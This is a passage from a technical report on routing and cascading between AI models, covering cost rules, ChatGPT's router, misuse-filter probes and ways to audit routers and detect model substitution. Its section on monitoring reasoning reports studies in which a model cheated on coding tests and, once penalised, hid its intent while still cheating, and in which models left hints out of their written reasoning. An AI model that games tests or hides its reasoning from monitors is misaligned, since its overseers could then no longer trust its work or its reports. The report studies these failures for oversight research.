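$$d < 1 - \frac{c_1}{c_2}.$$

If the first model costs 1 per question and the second costs 20, the cascade saves money as long as it escalates fewer than 95% of questions. If they cost 10 and 20, the limit is 50%. People with hard questions also wait for two models instead of one.

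### Judging the question

A router that chooses a model from the question alone avoids generating answers that are then discarded, but it has less information to decide with. *RouteLLM* (2024) trained such routers to choose between a strong and a weak model. Part of the training data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. According to *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), RouteLLM used 80,000 of these comparisons and 120,000 synthetic examples to estimate the probability that the strong model would win on a given question. If that probability is above a threshold, the question goes to the strong model.

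There are four versions of the estimate:

- One gives each model a rating based on past contests, with more weight on contests about similar questions. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between the ratings into a probability of winning.
- Another, matrix factorization, learns a short list of numbers for every model and every question and combines them into a score.
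- A third retrains BERT, a small language model from 2018, as a classifier.
- The last uses a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters.

The rating version is the easiest to inspect, since a person could look up which past contests counted most. But a neural network determines which questions are similar, so even this router is only partly transparent. The Llama router is larger than some of the models people route between.

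A vote for the strong model also doesn't prove that the weak one was wrong, since both answers may be correct and one better written. The router therefore estimates a gain in preference, not the gain in accuracy, $p_2 - p_1$, from the two-model rule. For questions with no checkable answer, preference may be the best signal available. RouteLLM cut costs by more than half in some tests without losing quality, but a fair test of any router also has to compare it with simple rules.

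### One theory for both

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, treat the two designs as special cases of one decision problem. For every model $i$, the system estimates the quality $\hat q_i$ of its answer to the question and the cost $\hat c_i$ of getting it. The best router picks the model with the highest value of

$$\hat q_i - \lambda \hat c_i,$$

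where $\lambda$ is set so that average spending stays within the budget. When two models tie, the router may have to choose between them at random to use the budget exactly. With only two models, this is the two-model rule again, with a penalty of $\lambda(c_2 - c_1)$ for using the expensive one.

A cascade makes this choice repeatedly. After each answer, it updates its estimates and compares stopping with every possible continuation. Suppose the first model costs 1 and gives a rambling answer, so the cascade lowers the answer's estimated quality to 0.3. The second model costs 2 and has an estimated quality of 0.6. At $\lambda = 0.1$, stopping is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and continuing is worth 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the cascade continues. At $\lambda = 1$, the values are −0.7 and −2.4, so it stops, even though the answer is probably bad.

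Most cascades are simpler and escalate whenever the latest answer scores below a threshold. Dekoninck and colleagues prove that this is optimal only under narrow conditions. Each model must cost the same on every question, the estimated quality of each model that has not yet run must be the same on every question, and a chain must be exactly as good as its last model. The second condition resembles a finding by Jitkrittum and colleagues that a confidence threshold is enough for classifiers if the fallback is equally reliable on every case.

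Their own design, cascade routing, drops the fixed order. It can start with any model, skip some, or try a cheap model after an expensive one has failed. With $k$ models there are up to $2^k$ combinations to compare, so if adding a model to a set makes the trade-off worse, the algorithm ignores every larger set that contains the resulting set.

They tested the designs on RouterBench, which stores eleven models' answers to questions from seven benchmarks. They simulated the quality estimates by adding random noise to the true quality. The scores below are average quality in percent over a range of budgets, from the price of the cheapest model to that of the most expensive. The top row is a baseline that mixes models in fixed proportions regardless of the question.

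| Strategy, with eleven models | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mix | 70.5 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Router | 83.3 | 74.6 | 72.7 |
| Threshold cascade | 84.5 | 73.6 | 69.8 |
| Optimal cascade | 84.5 | 75.1 | 70.3 |
| Cascade routing | 87.2 | 77.6 | 74.4 |

Cascade routing is best in every column, but noise in the estimates affects the results more than the choice of design does. When the estimates are poor, both cascades do slightly worse than the fixed mix.

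Real tasks differ a lot in how good the estimates can be. On SWE-Bench, where models fix software bugs, the system could run tests on each attempted fix. With ten models, cascade routing scored 54.1, a router 40.5 and a threshold cascade 38.5. The threshold cascade did badly because a test either passes or fails, so it could only accept every answer or keep going until one passed. The second option meant running model after model on bugs that none of them could fix. The experiment used the benchmark's own correct tests, which made the estimates better than they would usually be in practice. A programmer with a new bug would have to write the tests or have a model write them.

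A router scored 58.2 on a mixture of mathematics and programming questions, with one model specialised in each. Cascade routing scored the same, while the threshold cascade scored much lower, at 47.0. The router was given a label for the benchmark each question came from, which identified the question as mathematics or code. A two-line rule that anyone can read could also route questions by that label.

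Dekoninck and colleagues had no accurate estimate for multiple-choice and general reasoning questions, so they used the probabilities that the models assigned to their own words. On these questions, which are probably closer to what people ask a general chatbot, cascade routing led the other methods by about one point at most.

### ChatGPT's router

OpenAI brought routing to a mass audience when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had confirmed that GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a system of models, with a router that switched to deeper reasoning when needed. According to OpenAI's launch post, the router took into account the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this", and it kept learning from signals such as users switching models by hand.

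Outsiders can't easily tell whether a product contains a router. William Falcon, the head of Lightning AI, told Fortune that OpenAI's models are a black box, so GPT-4 might already have had one. GPT-5's router became noticeable mainly when it broke. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the router had been out of action for part of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". He promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

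In September 2025, OpenAI announced that when its system detected signs of acute distress, ChatGPT would send the conversation to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected" (quoted in Reece, 2025). This use of routing was unrelated to saving money. Later that month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the tests in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). He said that the router chose a model for each message separately, that any switch away from the user's model was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

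The Decoder objected that users got no notice of a switch and would learn of it only by asking. This disclosure is weak because users have to ask at the right moment, before a later message goes back to the original model. Somebody in acute distress is unlikely to ask which model is replying, so the people most affected by the router were the least likely to find out about it. Even users who asked could not check the reason for the switch, since the name of a model doesn't reveal which words triggered it.

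With GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, OpenAI moved part of the routing decision into the models. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the "Auto" setting still routed each query to a model, but the fast model, Instant, could now also decide when to think before responding. Because Instant answers whether or not it thinks first, users can't tell from the model's name how much thinking went into the answer.

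OpenAI then withdrew the router from most of its users. According to The Decoder, which cites reporting by WIRED, people on the free plan and the $5 subscription instead got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, by default. The likely reason, according to The Decoder, is that reasoning models can take minutes and most people don't want to wait.

In December 2025, ChatGPT stopped routing questions by difficulty for hundreds of millions of people, but not for those on the more expensive subscriptions. This doesn't by itself show that it also stopped switching sensitive conversations to a different model. ChatGPT's models have changed since then, so the December arrangement is a poor guide to who gets which model in late 2026.

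### Routers for companies and programmers

Businesses have become more interested in routers. Fortune (2026) reported in August that cost was only one reason. Florian Douetteau, the head of the AI company Dataiku, said that restrictions on access to Anthropic's Fable model had made customers rethink their dependence on a single supplier. A router lets them switch suppliers, but it also means that the model deciding a case can change for commercial or political reasons unrelated to the case.

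Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) announced a router for such customers on 30 September. AI Gateway is a service that passes requests from a company's software to AI models, and Auto Router picks the model for each request. A classifier running on Cloudflare's own network judges the request, and the system balances the expected quality of the answer against the price. As of October 2026 the router was in public beta, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway, Picking a Model per Request* (2026). The classifier gives each request four scores:

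- complexity
- ambiguity
- stakes
- context dependence

The score for stakes is the most interesting addition, because the two-model rule assumes that every wrong answer costs 1. If a wrong answer costs $s$ instead, passing the case on is worthwhile when

$$s\,(p_2 - p_1) > c.$$

If $c = 0.05$ and the expensive model improves accuracy by only 0.02, an ordinary request should stay with the cheap model. A request with ten times the stakes should go to the expensive one, since 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, which is more than $c$.

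Practitioners quoted by InfoQ doubted that a router could keep track of the stakes during a long agent session, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. For example, an agent may reach a step that reads "delete the old files". The step looks short and simple, but whether it is dangerous depends on an instruction forty steps earlier about which server to work on. A router that scores one request at a time can miss the danger unless it also reads the history.

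In Cloudflare's own benchmark, Auto Router cost a third as much as always using Claude Opus 5.5, but its success rate was ten percentage points lower. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how serious a failure would be. If Opus succeeded on 80% of tasks, the router would succeed on 70%, and failures would rise by half, from 20 to 30 in every 100 tasks. That may be fine for drafting product descriptions but not for changing customers' account details.

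Cursor, which makes a programming tool, describes a router trained on how models perform in developers' real work instead of on benchmark scores. It uses signals from the current request and the recent conversation, which should help somewhat with long sessions. Cursor reports that one setting gives higher user satisfaction than Anthropic's Fable at 68% lower cost, and that another outperforms Claude Opus 4.8 at 41% lower cost. Satisfaction is a convenient but limited measure, because a developer may be happy with code whose bug only appears a month later.

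The customer who sets up a router like Cloudflare's is usually not the person affected by its answers. A shop might use one to answer shoppers' questions about refunds. The shop's programmers can record which model handled each question, but a shopper learns this only if the shop decides to show it.

### What a person can inspect

The transparent share is zero in all of these systems, although a small language model is cheaper to study than a large one. Other parts of a system can be more transparent than its models. For example, "The tests failed, so another model tried" is a complete and checkable reason for an escalation. Cloudflare's four scores resemble the named concepts in a concept bottleneck model. If the system recorded low stakes for a request to delete a database, a person could see the error, but not why the classifier made it.

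The applicant loses an explanation when the lender's rule list defers, but escalating from a chatbot to a reasoning model can give people more to read. The reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, often at length. If those steps show how it reached the answer, the hard cases would be easier to inspect than the easy ones, which would partly reverse the usual worry that this design makes hard cases harder to inspect.

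There is good evidence that written reasoning can help a checker. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, from 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks and looked for cases where it cheated on the tests instead of solving the problem. A second, weaker language model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it could see only the actions and outputs.

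The same experiments showed that training can remove this advantage. When the researchers penalised the model for reasoning that mentioned cheating, it learned to omit its intention to cheat but often still cheated. Training models to produce acceptable-looking reasoning may therefore make that reasoning useless as evidence of their behaviour.

Written reasoning can also be incomplete without any such training. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had evidently changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time in these cases, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models mentioned hints less often on a harder set of questions than on an easier one, which is a problem for a system that reserves written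 reasoning for hard questions.

But a hint lets a model skip the work. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that reasoning is more informative when the model can't do the task without writing it down. In their 2025 experiments, models given such tasks struggled to hide what they were doing from a checker unless they got substantial help. So the test should be whether the model needs the written steps to reach its answer, not how difficult the question is. A model usually needs them for a long calculation, but it may not need them to judge a borderline loan application, where the reasoning could easily be a justification for an answer it had already chosen.

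Users also have limited access to written reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in 2024, it showed users a summary and withheld the full text. ChatGPT later added an "Answer now" button, which cuts the thinking short, according to The Decoder. Written reasoning is therefore mainly useful to the company that runs the model. Even for the company, it is only evidence about a decision, whereas the lender's rule list is the decision procedure itself.

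### Misuse filters that start with a probe

Some cascades decide whether to block a conversation rather than how to answer it. AI companies want to stop people from getting help with, for example, chemical weapons, but running a large classifier on every conversation is expensive. Two papers from January 2026, one from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind, describe a much cheaper first stage.

The initial check is a linear probe. While a language model processes text, it produces many thousands of internal numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Since the model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. Only conversations that the probe flags as suspicious go on to a larger classifier, which is itself a language model.

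*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the Anthropic paper, trained its probe on activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, the model the filter protects. The probe was nearly as accurate as separate classifiers built from small language models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Its mistakes also tended to differ from theirs more than two such classifiers' mistakes differed from each other. Combining the probe's score with a classifier's score therefore gave better results than their similar accuracy would suggest.

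Sending cases through two checks reduces false alarms, because the system blocks a harmless conversation only if both flag it. Suppose the probe flags 4% of harmless conversations and the large classifier flags 2% of those. The system then blocks 0.08% of harmless conversations and runs the large classifier on about 4% of the traffic. But a harmful conversation gets through if the probe misses it, however good the large classifier is. Designers therefore set the probe's threshold low and accept more escalations.

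Anthropic's figures improved a lot in a year. The earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points. The 2026 system needed one-fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier run on every exchange, and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

An average like this can hide a heavier burden on some users. The 2025 classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of chemistry-related questions that the model would have answered, about nine times the average increase. The 2026 average is much lower, but the rate for chemists could still be several times the rate for everyone else.

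*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, uses two thresholds on the probe's score. Conversations below the lower threshold pass, those above the upper one are classed as harmful, and only those in between go to a language model prompted to judge them. Moving the thresholds apart sends more conversations to the language model, so the designer can choose how much compute to use. The paper finds that combining the probe with the language model gives the best accuracy while using little compute. Wang and Lin's linear hybrid also uses two cut-offs and sends the cases between them to an opaque model.

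The Gemini researchers measured false alarms separately on several kinds of harmless text, including short requests that tend to set off filters, "hard negatives" that resemble harmful requests, multi-turn conversations, and long samples of random traffic. They used the long samples only for the final test, not for training or tuning, which makes them a stricter check.

A linear probe has the simplest formula of any router in these systems, a weighted sum and a cut-off. But its inputs are a language model's activations, and nobody can check an activation the way the lender's applicants can check a late payment against their bank statements.

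## Verifying the router

An auditor could check four things about a router: that it routes cases as its designer specified, that the transparent model is rarely wrong on the cases it keeps, that guarantees proved for the separate models hold for the whole system, and that the operator runs the router it has declared. Each check needs its own methods, and passing one is weak evidence about the rest. For example, a router can match its specification exactly and still leave the transparent model with cases that should go to the opaque one, and a good specification doesn't help if the operator runs a different router.

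### Where the cases go

In the lender's system, an application goes to the neural network if it falls into either of these groups:

- at most one missed payment and no steady income
- at most one missed payment, a steady income, and credit use of 20% or more

Each group is a box, a set of cases defined by separate limits on each feature. An auditor can answer questions about boxes exactly, for every possible applicant, without any test data. For example, nobody with three missed payments can reach the network, because both boxes exclude them. Some applicants who use less than 5% of their credit don't get a readable decision. An applicant who uses 3% and has a clean record but no steady income falls in the first box and goes to the network.

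Trees allow the same check. In the Multistage Defer Trees of Heile and colleagues, a case reaches the opaque model only if it lands in a deferring leaf of every tree. Each deferring leaf is a box, so the deferred region is a list of overlaps, one for each combination of deferring leaves across the trees. Their bike-rental example has two deferring leaves in the first tree and three in the second, which makes at most six boxes. Some overlaps are empty, such as when one tree defers people aged 20 or under and the next defers people over 25, and the training software finds and discards those. But the number of combinations multiplies with every tree, so six trees with five deferring leaves each could produce 15,625 boxes. A computer can check that many quickly, but they are too many for a person to read.

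A router that compares a weighted sum with a cut-off is also easy to check over a box, where each feature has a fixed range. The sum is highest when each feature is at whichever end of its range raises it, and lowest when each is at the other end. This method does not work for neural networks. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, note that even checking whether a standard network's answer stays the same in a small neighbourhood of one input is NP-complete. This means there is probably no algorithm that always does it quickly. Practical tools return "unknown" for the cases they cannot prove.

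The linear probes that screen conversations for misuse have this difficulty one step earlier. An auditor can work out exactly which activations pass the cut-off, but not which conversations produce them, so verifying routers like these has to rely on samples.

### How often the kept cases are wrong

An auditor may know exactly which applicants the rule list keeps and still not know how many it gets wrong. For that, the lender has to count mistakes on a calibration set and allow for luck. If the true error rate on kept cases is $b$, the chance of seeing no mistakes in $m$ of them is $(1-b)^m$. The upper bound on $b$ at 95% confidence is the value that makes this chance 5%:

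$$(1-b)^m = 0.05.$$

With $m = 300$, the solution is $b \approx 0.01$, so a perfect record on 300 kept cases bounds the error rate at about 1%. A bound of 0.1% requires a perfect record on about 3,000. One mistake in 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%, and the lender then needs about 470 cases in total, with no further mistakes, to get back to 1%.

These numbers include only the cases the model keeps. At 80% coverage, the lender needs about 375 labelled cases to get 300 kept ones. At 3% coverage, which Luo and colleagues' best language model reached on medical exam questions, the lender would need 10,000. The lender also can't count mistakes among its refusals unless it lends to some of those applicants as an experiment, because otherwise it never learns whether they would have repaid.

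Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, turned this kind of bound into a method for choosing a confidence threshold. The designer picks a maximum error rate $r^*$ and an acceptable probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails. If the model makes $k$ mistakes on $m$ kept cases, the upper bound $b$ solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}b^j(1-b)^{m-j} = \delta,$$

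which reduces to the earlier equation when $k = 0$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The method then searches for the lowest threshold that passes:

1. Sort the calibration cases by confidence and put the threshold in the middle.
2. Compute the upper bound on the error rate for the cases above the threshold.
3. If the bound is below $r^*$, lower the threshold to keep more cases. If not, raise it.
4. Repeat, halving the range each time, until one position is left.

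The search tests several thresholds, and each test is another chance to be lucky. Suppose a designer tries 20 unrelated routers, all with a true error rate of 1%. Each has about a 5% chance of a perfect record on 300 kept cases, so the chance that at least one of them gets it is about 64%. Thresholds on a single score overlap heavily, which makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore divide $\delta$ by the number of search steps, which is about $\log_2$ of the number of calibration cases. With 5,000 cases there are 13 steps, and for $\delta = 0.05$ the perfect record needed for a 1% bound grows from 300 cases to about 550. (Their proof treats the thresholds as fixed in advance, although the search picks each one from earlier results. This should do little harm if the error rate falls steadily as the threshold rises.)

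They tested the method with $\delta = 0.001$. On CIFAR-10, with a network that was 93.5% accurate overall, the method could guarantee an error rate of at most 1% while the network answered 79% of new cases. The measured error rate on those cases was 0.9%. On the harder CIFAR-100, a 2% guarantee left only 21% coverage. On ImageNet, the same guarantee left 59% coverage when an answer counted as right if the true label was among the network's top five guesses, and 26% when only the top guess counted.

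*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) generalizes such methods. For each threshold, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is too high, and the designer may use the threshold only if the data reject that hypothesis. This allows other ways to correct for repeated testing.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, used one of them, fixed-sequence testing, for a cascade of language models that judge which of two texts is better. A judgement counts as right if it agrees with the majority of human annotators. For a single judge, the procedure starts at the strictest threshold and works downwards. It computes the same exact upper bound at each threshold, stops at the first one that fails, and keeps the last one that passed.

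The procedure can test each threshold at the full level $\delta$. It can return a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes by luck. It tests that threshold once and stops if it fails, so the chance of a false guarantee is at most $\delta$, however many thresholds are on the list.

Jung and colleagues also assume that the error rate tends to rise as the threshold falls. The guarantee holds without this assumption, but coverage may drop, because one unlucky failure at a high threshold ends the search. The search also has to start at a threshold that keeps enough cases. With a 10% error limit and a $\delta$ of 0.033, a threshold that keeps fewer than 33 cases can't pass the test even with no errors.

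For the cascade, Jung and colleagues set each judge's threshold on the cases that earlier judges passed on, and divide $\delta$ by the number of judges. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the judges' error rates, so it is within the limit if each of theirs is. The last judge can also abstain, whereas the lender's network has to decide every application it receives. A guarantee of this kind could therefore cover the rule list's decisions but not the whole system's.

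The experiments ran the cascade, with Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges, on summaries of online posts and on chatbot conversations. They used 500 calibration cases and 1,000 random splits of each dataset. The design allowed 10% of the runs to miss the target.

| Method | Coverage, summaries | Runs reaching 90% agreement | Coverage, chats | Runs reaching 85% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
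| GPT-4, trusting its own confidence | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold fitted without a test | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with fixed-sequence testing | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The middle row shows the result without any allowance for luck. A threshold that only just reaches the target on one sample will miss it on about half of the others. Allowing for luck did not reduce coverage much, although the comparison isn't exact because the cascade also had two more judges. Most of the coverage depends on a good confidence score. Jung and colleagues got theirs by showing the judge examples of different annotators' choices, asking it to predict each annotator's verdict, and averaging the predictions. For GPT-4 on one dataset, this cut the calibration error from 0.22 to 0.10.

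All these guarantees hold only if new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration set. They are also only averages. If the rule list decides 8,000 applications with an error rate of 1%, it makes 80 mistakes, and all 80 could fall on the same 160 recent immigrants without violating the guarantee. To rule that out, the lender needs to check that group separately, and a bound of 1% requires 300 kept cases from the group with no errors. If the lender tests ten groups, it should correct for the multiple tests, which raises the number to about 530 cases per group. Even then, the bound doesn't give a probability for any one applicant, because individual risks within a group that averages 1% may range from almost zero to 50%.

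### Whether verified parts make a verified whole

The cascade's error rate is an average of its models' error rates, because only one model decides each case. Guarantees that compare two cases may not hold for the cascade even if they hold for each model, because the router may send the two cases to different models.

Local robustness is a guarantee of this kind. A classifier is locally robust at an input if no change to that input up to a chosen size $\epsilon$ alters its answer. A certifier is a program that tries to prove this for a given input. A sound certifier never issues a false certificate, but it may fail to certify an input at which the classifier is robust. Researchers have tried to certify more inputs by putting several classifiers, each with a certifier, in a cascade. The cascade runs them in order and returns the first certified answer with its certificate. If no answer is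 certified, it returns the last model's answer without a certificate.

Mangal and colleagues prove that such a cascade can issue false certificates even when the certifier of every model in it is sound. Their counterexample needs only two models. Here it is with invented numbers for the lender, where the only feature is credit use and $\epsilon$ is one percentage point:

- Model 1 refuses anyone above 19.5%, so its refusals get a certificate above 20.5%.
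- Model 2 approves anyone below 21.5%, so its approvals get a certificate below 20.5%.

An applicant at 20% is too close to model 1's boundary for a certificate, so the case moves on to model 2, which approves it with a certificate. For an applicant at 20.8%, model 1 refuses with a certificate and the cascade stops. The two applicants differ by 0.8 points, less than $\epsilon$, and get opposite decisions, so both of the cascade's certificates are false. Each model's own certificate is still true, because model 1 refuses everyone from 19.8% to 21.8% and model 2 approves everyone from 19% to 21%. The cascade's certificates fail because the small change moved the case from one model to the other, and each model's certificate covers only that model's own decisions.

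To see how often this happens, Mangal and colleagues attacked cascades of two to seven neural networks that other researchers had built and published. The attack looks for a nearby image where an earlier model gets a certificate for a different answer, or where all the earlier models lose their certificates and the last one changes its answer. One cascade for handwritten digits gave correct, certified answers on 96.3% of test images (97% in the paper's abstract). The attack found counterexamples for 88% of those, and the cascade was right and withstood the attack on 11.2% of all test images. Its best single network had valid certificates for 95.5%. For a cascade built to withstand larger changes, the share fell from 65.4% to 7.7% under attack.

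The damage was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the attack broke between 3% and 18% of the certificates. Mangal and colleagues write that the cascades were almost always less robust than their best single model, but their table supports this only for digits. On all seven CIFAR-10 cascades, accuracy under attack stayed above the best single model's certified accuracy. Even so, a 3% failure rate means the certificates aren't proofs, and a stronger attack might break more of them.

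Their alternative is weighted voting. Every model votes on every case, and the answer with the most votes wins. The result gets a certificate only if

$$\text{certified votes for the winner} > \text{certified votes for any rival} + \text{all uncertified votes}.$$

A change smaller than $\epsilon$ cannot alter a certified vote. At worst, it moves every uncertified vote to the strongest rival, and the inequality ensures that the winner still wins. Suppose five models have one vote each. If three have certificates for "approve", one has a certificate for "refuse" and one has no certificate, then 3 > 1 + 1 and the approval is certified. If one of the three approving models loses its certificate, then 2 < 1 + 2 and the approval is no longer certified.

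Voting can certify more cases than any single model does. Mangal and colleagues describe three models that each certify a different 50 of 100 cases, with exactly two models certifying each of 75 cases. The vote then certifies all 75. On real datasets they found such gains hard to achieve, because the models have to differ enough to cover new cases and agree enough to form majorities. Voting also defeats the purpose of a hybrid, because running every model on every case saves no computation, and the opaque models can influence every decision unless the readable one holds more than half the votes.

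When a hybrid's routing is readable, as with the lender's list of boxes, an auditor can also work out every model that could receive an application within $\epsilon$ of a given one. Control engineers write similar proofs about the logic that switches between controllers. For a steady earner with a clean record who uses 18% of her credit, line 2 decides every application within one point of hers, so her approval is robust to changes in credit use of that size. For someone at 19.5%, the network decides some of the applications within one point, and the auditor would have to show that it approves all of those too.

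### Whether the operator runs the declared router

Everything so far assumes that the operator wants the router to work as described. In *Confidential Guardian*, Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) consider a lender that wants to avoid lending to a certain group but fears that open refusals might attract a regulator. So the lender trains its model to report low confidence for that group, and what looks like caution sends those applicants into a slow, demanding review that many will abandon.

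The attack, called Mirage, changes the training objective only for the targeted group. For cases in that group, training pushes the model's probabilities close to equal, with a small surplus $\varepsilon$ for the right answer. With two possible answers and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the right one gets 0.6 and the wrong one 0.4. The model still picks the right answer, but its confidence falls below any sensible threshold, so the router defers the case.

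In one experiment on loan data, the attack targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home-improvement loan, about 2% of all cases. Accuracy stayed almost unchanged, at 91.8% overall and 93.7% within the group, so an audit of accuracy would have found nothing wrong. But a model that is right 94% of the time when its confidence is about 0.6 is badly calibrated, which an auditor can measure. In the range of scores that the attack aimed for, confidence and accuracy differed by 11 percentage points.

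The lender may not want to show its model to an auditor, and could report false scores if it kept the model secret. Rabanser and colleagues get around this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for convincing somebody that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The audit has four steps:

1. The lender publishes a cryptographic commitment, which binds it to one particular model without revealing the model.
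2. The auditor supplies labelled reference cases.
3. The lender runs the model on them and proves that the scores came from the committed model.
4. The lender proves that, in every range of scores, the gap between confidence and accuracy is below a public limit.

The auditor learns only whether the model passed. For the loan model, the proof took 0.42 seconds per reference case, or about seven minutes for 1,000 cases. For a larger network that predicts age from photographs of faces, the proof would take an estimated 333 seconds per case, or nearly four days for 1,000.

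The audit works only if the reference cases include enough people from the targeted group, and an auditor who doesn't know which group to suspect may miss the problem. A failed audit doesn't prove bad intent, since models are often miscalibrated by accident. A lender could also pass the audit while still deferring the group's cases, because the audit checks only whether reported confidence matches accuracy. The lender could make the model less accurate for the group instead of making it understate its confidence. If the model is then right only 60% of the time, a confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated. The lender loses little by this, because it never acts on the deferred answers. In the loan example, overall accuracy would fall by about 0.7 points. The lender could also avoid collecting the data the model needs to judge these people well.

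A published rule list is harder to abuse in this way. Anyone could read a rule that defers people under 35 with low credit scores, although a lender could still disguise it by replacing age with a correlated feature. An applicant who knows the rules and her own record can also work out, without cryptography, whether line 1 or line 2 should have decided her case.

People who use language models through a middleman have no such list. They may ask for one model and get another, on some or all requests. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 resellers of access to well-known models whose services had been used in 187 research papers. They tested three of them in depth, across 24 combinations of reseller and model. Eleven of the 24 failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's responses with those of known models, and three more deviated substantially.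 On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 84% right through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. A fingerprint match is only probabilistic evidence, and low scores can have other causes, such as unstable service. The sample also left out companies that disclose how they route requests, so the failure rate doesn't apply to them.

Small substitutions are much harder to catch. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested what a customer could detect:

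- Quantization stores a model's numbers with less precision to make it cheaper to run. Classifiers trained to tell a quantized model's text from the original's were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.
- Asking the model what it is reveals at most its family and maker, and a hidden instruction can make it name another.
- A statistical comparison of outputs lost its power when only 20% of the answers came from the substitute.
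- A provider can recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model.

The probabilities a model assigns to its words are a stronger signal, but many providers don't release them, and they vary somewhat with hardware and software even for the same model.

In partial substitution, a provider sends some of a customer's requests to another model without telling the customer. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, an audit that estimates what fraction of requests is substituted. It asks for random digits or short random strings, which language models produce with characteristic biases. Some responses are "tells" that the advertised model would hardly ever give. If a share $\epsilon$ of requests goes to a substitute that produces a tell with probability $q$, the chance of seeing no tells in $m$ requests is $(1-\epsilon q)^m$.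 The same formula gives the chance of a perfect record on kept cases, with mistakes in place of tells. If 10% of requests go to the substitute and half of its responses are tells, about 60 requests give a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

With models accessed through the routing company OpenRouter, IRIS caught a 30% substitution 85% of the time using 80 requests, and wrongly flagged an honest service 1.7% of the time. These rates apply to the 218 of 272 model pairs that differed enough to tell apart. The other 54 included closely related models, which are natural choices for a discreet substitution. In the IRIS team's own comparison, an earlier method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) was much worse at detecting partial substitution.

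When IRIS compared companies that all offered the same open model, it distinguished 14 of 15 pairs because of differences in precision and software. A positive result can therefore reflect a technical difference rather than fraud. The estimated fraction also applies only to requests for random digits. A router that sends only difficult questions to a different model, as most routers in this report do, may treat all these requests alike.

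Customers don't have to guess which model is running if the operator can prove it. Cai and colleagues recommend doing this with trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a processor that can attest which program and model are running. In their test on a small language model, using one reduced total output by 15% with a single user and by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. Customers then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the operator, and the operator has to agree to use the hardware.

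Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriRouter*, prove the routing decision itself. Their system is for independent companies that pass requests on to other firms' models. Such a router keeps a private index of example questions, each linked to a model. For a new question it looks up the most similar examples, and the models linked to those are eligible. The router commits to its index in advance, and an auditor who can see the index approves it. The customer then gets evidence for three claims about every answer:

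- A zero-knowledge proof shows that the chosen model was eligible under the committed index.
- A second proof shows that the router kept the customer's words and added only text from an approved collection.
- The model's provider signs the request it received and the answer it gave, so that the router cannot alter the answer or pass off a cheaper model's work.

The first proof takes 22 seconds on average and the second takes 4. General-purpose proof software needed four to twelve hours for the first. The customer waits only about 4 seconds longer per answer, or 0.1 seconds if the whole conversation stays with one model, probably because most of the proving happens while the model is writing.

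VeriRouter leaves the auditor to judge whether the index is any good. If the eligible models for a question include a cheap one and an expensive one, the router can choose the cheap one every time and still pass. The guarantee also requires providers to be honest and not collude with the router. That is plausible when the routing company is independent, but OpenAI owned both ChatGPT's router and the models behind it, so its signature would not have been an independent check.

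## Routers on kinds of input they were not tuned on

A router can pass an audit and fail a later one with the same rules, because different kinds of cases have started to arrive. The error limits that an auditor computes for cases the transparent model keeps assume that this doesn't happen. Most models make more mistakes on unfamiliar cases, but in a hybrid, whatever makes a case unfamiliar can also stop the router from passing it to the opaque model.

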